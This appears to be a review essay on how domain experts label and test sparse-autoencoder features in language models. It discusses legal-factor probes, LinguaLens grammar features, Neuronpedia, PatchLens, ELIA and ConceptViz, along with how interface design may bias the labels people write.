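Some of the chosen features may be less active when the factor is present, because Zhang and Ashley ranked features by how well they separated passages with the factor from passages without it, regardless of which group activated the feature more. The page for such a feature would show a lawyer mostly text without the factor.

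### Wording or law

Zhang and Ashley also tried a classifier that had no access to the language models and considered only which words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in a passage. Its AUC was nearly perfect too. The features may therefore respond to the wording instead of the legal facts, and Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that they can't tell which from their probe results.

Their published examples show how this could happen. Of four passages in which the plaintiff took no security measures, three contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". The industry and the type of information change from passage to passage, but a feature that responded only to this phrase would correctly identify three of the four. The test passages don't solve the problem, because they were generated the same way as the passages used to choose the features.

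There is also a theoretical reason to expect features to follow wording. When Ma and colleagues studied supposed reasoning features, they used a simplified mathematical model to show that the sparsity loss favours a fixed phrase over a meaning that people express in many ways. Suppose a recurring phrase contributes a component of length 1 along one direction of the model's activity. The rest of the meaning contributes just as much in total, but it is spread over 100 directions, with a length of 0.1 in each:

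$$1^2 = 100 \times 0.1^2$$

If the constant α in the sparsity loss is 0.4, a feature for the phrase with an activation of 0.8 reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.96 and adds only 0.32 to the sparsity loss, so training keeps it. A feature for one of the 100 small components could reduce the reconstruction loss by at most 0.01 but would add 0.04 to the sparsity loss, so training leaves all 100 switched off. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and nobody has shown that this happens with legal concepts.

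Zhang and Ashley propose testing the features on contrastive passages, which change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar. They suggest passages about security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff, and about access restrictions with no legal significance. The invented passages below apply this idea to the factor "the plaintiff adopted security measures". The last one instead keeps the legal fact and changes the wording.

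| Passage | Is the factor present? | A feature that follows wording | A feature that follows the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff locked up its formula and gave two employees the key. | yes | on | on |
| The defendant locked up its own formula and gave two employees the key. | no | on | off |
| The plaintiff locked up its customers' car park and gave two employees the key. | no | on | off |
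| The plaintiff taught each employee half of the formula. | yes | off | on |

With enough passages like these, the word-based classifier should do much worse. If the features still had a high AUC, they would have to be responding to more than wording.

A lawyer should write or at least check the passages, because a locked gate around the factory that holds the formula could well count as a security measure, and the car park in the third passage therefore has to be somewhere else. *AxBench* automates a simpler version of this test by having a language model write texts that use a related word in a different sense. That would catch a feature for contract law that activates on "consideration" in its everyday sense, but it wouldn't cover cases like the second passage in the table, where every word keeps its meaning and only the owner of the formula changes.

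### "Could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered"

Two of the 26 factors concern reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by examining it. One is that the plaintiff's information could be learned this way, and the other is that the defendant did learn it this way. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best match for both.

An automated label such as "reverse engineering" would fit this feature, but a lawyer would want to know whether the feature represents information that was reverse engineered or information that merely could have been. In US trade-secret law, taking apart a product bought on the open market is a lawful way to learn how it works, so a defendant who did this has a defence. If the information merely could have been learned this way, the defendant can argue that it was never much of a secret. Suppose the defendant bribed an employee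 for the design of a lock that any locksmith could have taken apart. The design could have been reverse engineered but wasn't, and a model that confused the two might wrongly conclude that the defendant had obtained it lawfully.

A high AUC doesn't rule out this confusion. When Zhang and Ashley tested features for "was reverse-engineered", only about 135 of the roughly 3,800 passages without the factor were about "could be reverse-engineered". A feature that couldn't tell the two apart would do no better than guessing on those passages, but they are so few that its AUC would fall by less than 0.02. A lawyer who knows that the distinction matters can ask for a direct comparison between the two sets of passages, which the study doesn't report.

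The other two models have a different best feature for each of these factors, though that alone doesn't show that either feature distinguishes one factor from the other. Each of these models has the same best feature for both factors in another pair: information that was available from public sources, and information that the plaintiff disclosed in a public forum. A lawyer might care about this difference too, because only the second is the plaintiff's own doing.

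### Where researchers have used lawyers' judgement

A limited search found no study in which practising lawyers inspected a language model's features. Researchers have mostly asked people with legal training to judge what models write or decide. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), law students assessed a model's written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) compared experts' ratings of legal arguments with how far the arguments persuaded models. They used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, so that no answer was uncontroversially right.

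In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied neurons inside language models, using multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law. When they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that they estimated contributed most to the right answers, accuracy usually fell close to zero. Neurons important for one legal test also tended to matter for the others, which may mean that some of them help answer legal questions from several countries.

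The comparison with random neurons is less clear than Onami and colleagues suggest. They report that switching off the same number of random neurons left performance almost unchanged, but on the Swiss questions doing so cut one model's accuracy from 39.8% to 7.4% and raised another's from 14.2% to 43.6%. The study also provides little evidence about particular legal concepts. A neuron that matters for exam questions could be related to contract law, to formal language or to choosing between options A and B, and no lawyer examined the neurons to find out which.

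### Grammar from textbooks

Linguists' concepts suit this approach well, because a small edit can often add or remove a grammatical construction without changing the rest of the sentence. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 145 categories from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness and metaphor. For each category, the team wrote five pairs of sentences by hand, with the construction in only one sentence of each pair. They then had language models expand the set to 50 pairs and edited the results. One pair for the verb "be" as a link between subject and description is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

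The team then searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that turn on when the construction is added and off when it is removed. They counted a feature as on when its activation reached its median. The sufficiency score is the share of pairs in which adding the construction turns the feature on, counting only pairs in which the feature is off without the construction. The necessity score is the share in which removing the construction turns the feature off, counting only pairs in which the feature is on with the construction. Here are two invented features for the passive voice, each tested on 50 pairs.

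| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| On in both sentences | 20 | 0 |
| On only in the passive sentence | 28 | 25 |
| On in neither sentence | 2 | 25 |
| Sufficiency | 28/30 = 0.93 | 25/50 = 0.50 |
| Necessity | 28/48 = 0.58 | 25/25 = 1.00 |

Feature A is too broad because it often stays on when the passive is gone, which lowers its necessity score. Feature B is too narrow and misses half the passives, which lowers its sufficiency score. Jing and colleagues combined the two scores the way F1 combines precision and recall. The average combined score for the chosen features was highest for Chinese syntax, at 0.86, and lowest for Chinese word structure, at 0.64. The researchers appear to have calculated these averages on the same sentences they used to choose the features, so new sentences would probably give lower scores.

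Some of the example pairs contain a grammatical error that a linguist should notice. For example, "He was able to stabilize the situation" is paired with "He was able to stable the situation", although the team's rules required both sentences to be correct. A feature that separates this pair could be responding to the suffix "-ize" or to the error.

In a further test with neighbouring categories, the past-tense feature activated on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 320 sentences with other endings, such as "-ing" and "-ness". Features for contrast and for intransitive verbs did almost as well. A feature that responds to wording is less of a problem for the past tense than for the legal factors, since the ending "-ed" is a large part of what the category means. For politeness or metaphor, responding to wording is much the same problem as it is in law, because people can be polite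 without saying "please".

GPT-4o made the final choice among the ten best candidates for each category, based on where each candidate was active. Three linguistics experts reviewed 290 of these choices.

| | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: yes | 120 | 1 |
| Experts: no | 10 | 159 |

The experts and GPT-4o agreed on 279 of the 290 features, a kappa of about 0.92. That is much higher than most agreement figures for features, but the experts had an easier task, since they only had to decide whether a feature matched a category they already knew. Jing and colleagues don't say whether the experts saw GPT-4o's answers first or how often the experts agreed with one another. In the paper's table, the experts rejected ten features that GPT-4o had accepted and accepted only one that it had rejected, so they were stricter than GPT-4o, although the paper describes them as more lenient.

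The features had modest effects on what the model wrote. People couldn't easily see the effect of changing one feature, so the team had GPT-4o compare the texts. Strengthening politeness features made the text more polite 60% of the time, compared with 32% for random features. Removing them made it less polite 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random features. For the past tense, removing the features worked 48% of the time, little better than the 44% for random features. These features are good at detecting the past tense, but the model may have other ways to produce it.

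### Testing for features that detect mistakes

Starting from a concept also lets researchers test a claim about what a model contains. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, asked whether models have features that detect grammatical mistakes and lower the probability the model gives the sentence. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that linguists designed to test 13 areas of grammar. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, as in "The keys are here" and "The keys is here".

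In six models, they found the features that were more active on the incorrect sentences and removed them. If these features detect mistakes, three things should happen:

- The incorrect sentences become more likely.
- The correct sentences stay about as likely as before.
- The incorrect sentences gain more than the correct ones.

The first condition was often met, but the other two often were not. In GPT-2, removing the features for subject-verb agreement made the incorrect sentences about 30% more likely, but also the correct ones about 26% more likely. The features seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general. In the researchers' statistical tests, only one area of grammar in one model met all three conditions.

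A labeller who saw only the passages could easily have called these features "agreement errors", because they are more active on sentences with such errors. Hardy and Padó's result doesn't rule out error detectors in the models. As they point out, the detectors could be spread over several layers, or the autoencoders could have merged them into other features.

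## How tools for people without machine-learning training are designed

Hardy and Padó removed features by writing code. A linguist who doesn't program can do only what a website allows, and the site's design determines what they see first and which tests are easy to run.

### Neuronpedia, from game to research platform

Many of the feature pages and labels described so far come from Neuronpedia, a site that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He then turned it into a game in which the public labeled the neurons. Players saw one neuron at a time, with the passages that activated it most strongly, and could vote for an existing label or write a new one, which a language model then scored. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls hoping that the results could be used to train models to explain neurons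 accurately.

Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment, by contrast, human labels scored well below automated ones. The results may differ partly because players who liked GPT-4's label could vote for it, so they probably wrote new labels mostly where GPT-4's was poor. The scoring was also crude and often ignored context. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, the label "the word 'cat'" could beat the correct one. Lin doesn't break down the players by profession, so the scores don't show how well domain experts did.

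Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) describes the new site as a platform for researchers who work with sparse autoencoders, and is written for readers who already know what those are.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can still add labels and vote on existing ones, according to its documentation, but these contributions are now a tiny part of the site. By March 2025 it had more than 50 million labels, so the 10,000 from the game would be about 0.02% of them. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations" and data on 8.6 million neurons on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. The game collected 10,000 labels, and there are 130 times as many community explanations, so most of them are probably automated labels that other researchers contributed.

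The site now covers about 40 models. Visitors can test and steer single features, trace how features influence one another on the way to an answer, or run an automated method to get a new label. A newer tool on the site comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong, 2026). The visitor sets up a chat, selects tokens and reads a machine-written description of the model's activity at each one.

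Neuronpedia has two ways to search its more than 50 million features. One compares the visitor's words with the features' labels, and the other runs the visitor's text through a model and lists the features that respond most strongly. The second is safer for a domain expert because it can find a feature whose label is wrong. A pharmacist who searches the labels for "anticoagulant" will miss an anticoagulant feature labelled "hospital procedures", but could find it by entering a sentence about warfarin. The pharmacist must still choose a model, a layer and an autoencoder first, and a pharmacist's training is little help with those choices.

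### Adapting research tools for beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website designed from the start for people with no background in AI research. The website has no features or labels, so it provides only indirect evidence about labelling. But its developers studied in unusual detail how such people handle a model's internal activity.

PatchLens offers two techniques, the logit lens and activation patching. The logit lens converts the list of numbers for a token at an intermediate layer into vocabulary scores, just as feature pages convert a feature's direction. The scores show which words the model would be closest to predicting if it stopped at that layer. Activation patching copies a list of numbers from one run of the model into another to test whether the output changes.

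In the developers' example, the user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same unfinished sentence about the Colosseum. Each sentence appears as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the top word from the logit lens. At layer 20, the cell for "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags this cell onto the cell for the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer. The model runs again and predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome".

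The copied numbers therefore carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. This one result doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for other landmarks. A researcher would repeat the patch across many layers, positions and pairs of sentences before drawing a general conclusion.

To plan the site, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens through a page of Python code. One student tested for stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting like this, but the student who tried the pilot example was "not sure" how to draw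 firm conclusions from it.

From this workshop and earlier research, Lincroft and colleagues identified five difficulties and set a design goal for each.

| Difficulty | Design goal | How PatchLens applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity has no readable form, and the usual charts assume experience | Show it as words, at the right place in the model | A grid of words, whose cells the user can also drag to change the model |
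| Running a technique is only one part of an experiment | Guide people through experiments before they design their own | Nine units with tasks and optional hints |
| An informative result can look like a fault | Begin with examples that give clear results | Prompts tested in advance, with the option to enter others at any time |
| A result doesn't show its own limits | Explain what each result does and doesn't show, beside the result | Explanations and a glossary within the interface |
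| The model differs from the chatbots people know | Use large models, and explain the differences first | Welcome screens, and models with up to 405 billion parameters |

Most of these difficulties would also affect someone who labels features. When a patch changes nothing, a researcher has a reason to look elsewhere, but a beginner can't tell whether the result is real or comes from a bad prompt or a broken website. A pharmacist would have the same trouble if an anticoagulant feature didn't activate on "warfarin", because the label could be wrong or feature absorption could have left a gap in the feature.

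Small details of a prompt can also make a tool's output misleading. When ten other philosophy students tried an early version of PatchLens, two lost confidence in it because a space at the end of a prompt had this effect. The developers changed the software to remove such spaces.

### What 61 beginners learned from PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that uses an interactive diagram of GPT-2 to teach how language models are built. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and excluded anyone with a formal background in AI. Each person used one site, chosen at random, in a session of about an hour, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated their own understanding. The analysis covers 61 people.

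| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Prompts run that weren't among the examples | 211 | 27 |
| Mental demand, median from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
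| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

The test results don't establish which site taught more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. One question used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught. Without that question, Transformer Explainer's lead falls from 1.22 questions to 0.91.

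PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, although they answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67%. When Lincroft and colleagues put the ratings and scores on the same scale, PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of the nine topics and Transformer Explainer users on one. The exact counts depend on how the ratings are converted. Even so, they are a reason for caution about any tool that lets people run successful experiments, since success may make them overconfident.

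The two groups differed most clearly in the prompts they tried. Most PatchLens users wrote their own, while 26 of the 27 prompts in the other group only added to the site's default sentence. This is partly due to the design, because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own. One prompt in the tutorial refers to a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can't, because the prompt is its only source of information about the user. One user replaced the colour with a kind of pet, and also asked for their mother's name. Fourteen users wrote their own versions of an arithmetic exercise. These users seem to have learned a form of question and applied it to new subjects.

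The percentages for trouble with the interface and for jargon come from short written answers, which two researchers sorted into categories. Their agreement before discussion was only 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is below the usual standard, but they then resolved every difference through discussion. The gap in the jargon percentages is probably real, because it is large and PatchLens teaches almost none of the field's vocabulary.

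The 13 questions covered how language models work in general, such as what "99% sure" means when a model writes it. None tested whether people could interpret a model's internal activity correctly. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still believe that one successful patch reveals where a model stores a fact. The researchers also did not recruit people for their knowledge of any subject. The philosophy students in the workshop and the early trial come closest to domain experts, but the workshop prompts that Lincroft and colleagues describe concern stereotypes and rhyme, not philosophy.

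### Adding machine-written explanations

PatchLens makes internal activity readable by showing it as words. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, instead keep the complex displays and have a second AI model explain them. The user enters a prompt, which ELIA runs through OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The website then offers three displays:

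- a heatmap of how much each input word influenced each output word
- a map that places the prompt among known kinds of task, such as naming capital cities
- a graph of the features active at each layer and the links between them

Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, writes a paragraph about each display. It also labeled every feature in the graph, based on the words that activate that feature most strongly. The user can explore individual features and see what happens when the software removes a path through the graph.

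Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with beginner or intermediate experience of language models, used the site for about an hour. They preferred interactive displays, such as the three-dimensional map of tasks, to the heatmap, which many found confusing. The full graph of features overwhelmed some of them, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each display. Beginners got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experienced users 100%. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the explanations reduced the gap between beginners and experts. But they report no comparison group without explanations, so the questions may have been easy. Beginners missed only about half a question out of nine on average, which left little room for any group to do better.

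The scores measure comprehension, but people can understand a wrong explanation. To catch errors, ELIA splits each explanation into separate claims and checks them against the data. Across the ten kinds of explanation, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. Ordinary code checks numerical claims, such as which layer was most active, but Qwen2.5-VL itself judges the more general ones under rules set by the developers.

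In one published example, the prompt was "The capital of France is", and the explanation described a model that moves from grammar in its early layers to geography in its later ones. But the list of active features showed nearly the reverse, with "country capitals" at layer 4 and "article structures" at layer 21. The checker still approved a claim about the early layers because it matched "a well-established general principle" that early layers handle grammar. A linguist who read the labels without the explanation might have noticed the mismatch.

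No participant in Eidt and Feldhus's study took part as a domain expert, and the "experts" in the results are students with more experience of language models. They could test interpretation by giving some users an explanation with a deliberate error and counting how many notice it.

### No code, and starting from a concept

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US computing service that runs large open models for researchers who lack the hardware. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes software that lets researchers record or change a model's internal activity on this service, but they must write Python code to use it. Workbench adds a visual interface. When NDIF opened Workbench to the public in October 2025, it invited people to explore a model with 405 billion parameters "without writing any code". The user works with an open model in the browser,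 and Workbench applies standard interpretability techniques and displays the results.

A post that NDIF shared at the time predicted that simple interfaces would make model internals accessible to domain experts and so make interpretability more useful in many fields. This prediction appears untested, since a limited search found no study of people using Workbench. Students in the philosophy workshop struggled with Python, but they also struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion, which suggests that removing the code will solve only part of the problem.

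ConceptViz users start with a concept instead of a model or a feature. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built the tool for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in all. The user types a concept such as "plant", and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording. The software compares this wording with Neuronpedia's automated feature labels and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest matches. For each group, it ranks the layers by how many of the matching features they contain, then orders the layers by their average rank across the three groups.

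The user picks a layer and sees its features on a map, where features with similar labels are close together. Clicking on a feature shows the words it promotes and a chart that compares its label with the passages. The chart ranks each passage twice, once by how strongly it activates the feature and once by how similar its meaning is to the label. For a good label, the two ranks roughly match. If a passage activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label, the label may be too narrow or wrong. If a passage fits the label closely but barely activates the feature, the label may be too broad.

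In one demonstration, a user examined a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed a passage with strong activation but a poor match to the label, in which "plant" meant a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant". Ma and colleagues found the same mistake among supposed reasoning features, but this user caught it without writing a counterexample.

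The user can then enter new sentences and steer the model. In a second demonstration, a user compared two features related to superheroes. One activated for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for older heroes such as Hercules, so the user labelled it as specific to entertainment and the other as heroes in general. The first label is reasonable, but the tests described for the other feature used superheroes such as Superman and Batman, so it might not activate for Hercules either.

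Twelve computer science students, all of whom already knew something about sparse autoencoders, tried the system. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a subject of their choice. On average, they rated every part of the system at least 4.4 out of 5, but Li and colleagues don't report how many found a suitable feature. They write that "two domain experts" carried out the demonstrations, but don't name the experts' domain. They describe the system's intended users as experts in language models.

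ConceptViz also has the weakness of any search by label. If a feature's automated label is wrong, the feature won't appear near the right concept on the map, and a specialist is unlikely to open its page.

### Design choices that could change a label

Some of these design choices could lead two equally knowledgeable people to different labels. Researchers have tested only a few of them.

The best-tested design choice is which examples the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues showed that automated labels are better on average when the passages come from the whole range of activations. For image models, *Beyond Top Activations* tested ways to choose the images that raters see. *Announcing Neuronpedia* says that feature pages have a test box because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. No one seems to have given two groups of domain experts different passages for the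 same features and compared their labels.

The effect of showing the automated label first has been argued about but not tested. Neuronpedia's feature pages put the label before everything else. One feature is labeled "elements related to user-generated content and feedback", and the words it promotes most are forms of "view" and "share". Its page has no example passages. Someone who saw only those words might think of buttons on a website, but someone who read the label first will probably think of user feedback.

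The earlier game had the same problem, since it also showed existing labels straight away. One player avoided looking at them until he had formed his own opinion, and suggested that the site hide them. Lin agreed that they could bias players, but he wanted them visible so that people wouldn't submit the same label twice.

The available evidence on such anchoring comes from related tasks. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and applied the results beyond what the methods support. They also cite an experiment with ChatGPT's recommendations in which a short lesson on how the model works and its limits made people reject more correct recommendations without making them less likely to accept wrong ones. If labels work the same way, a warning that "this label may be wrong" would help little, and hiding the label until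 the expert has written one might work better. A site could test this by hiding the label from half its visitors, then checking which group's labels better predict new passages.

Many sites also display a score beside the label, which may make a weak label look reliable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested these scores and found that a simple rule that did not use the label did better than Neuronpedia's displayed score in 735 of 1,001 scoring runs, and worse in only 89. A judge could therefore do well in such a test by using clues in how the software arranged the passages. The displayed scores averaged about 0.85, which visitors could easily take as strong support for the labels, though whether they do is untested.

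Designers also choose how much reference knowledge to build into a tool. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes a tool that starts from predefined concepts and looks for neurons that match them, and the immunologist who interpreted cell features had gene descriptions on the page. The case for including such knowledge rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A specialist with the relevant facts at hand should make fewer mistakes, but may also fit every feature to a category already on the screen. ELIA's checker illustrates this risk: it approved a doubtful claim because the claim agreed with a general rule.

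Researchers have also argued about whether to store disagreement without testing it. Neuronpedia keeps several labels for one feature and lets visitors vote and comment, which preserves more disagreement than a single official label would. But votes can mislead when people use different words for the same thing. Suppose three physicians vote for "heart attack", three for "myocardial infarction" and four for "unstable angina". "Unstable angina" wins, although six of the ten chose the same condition under two names. Margetis and colleagues recommend recording each physician's reasons, which could allow a site to merge the two names before counting.

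The PatchLens study suggests that designers should also consider which kinds of test a site demonstrates. Its users copied the forms of question in the tutorial and filled in their own content. A feature page could use the pharmacist's tests for warfarin in the same way. It could show one worked example, then ask the visitor for a sentence that uses the same word in another sense and a sentence that expresses the same meaning in other words. The study can't isolate the effect of the tutorial, because PatchLens differed from Transformer Explainer in many ways at once. Still, a cardiologist might find such a form easier to fill in than an empty test box.
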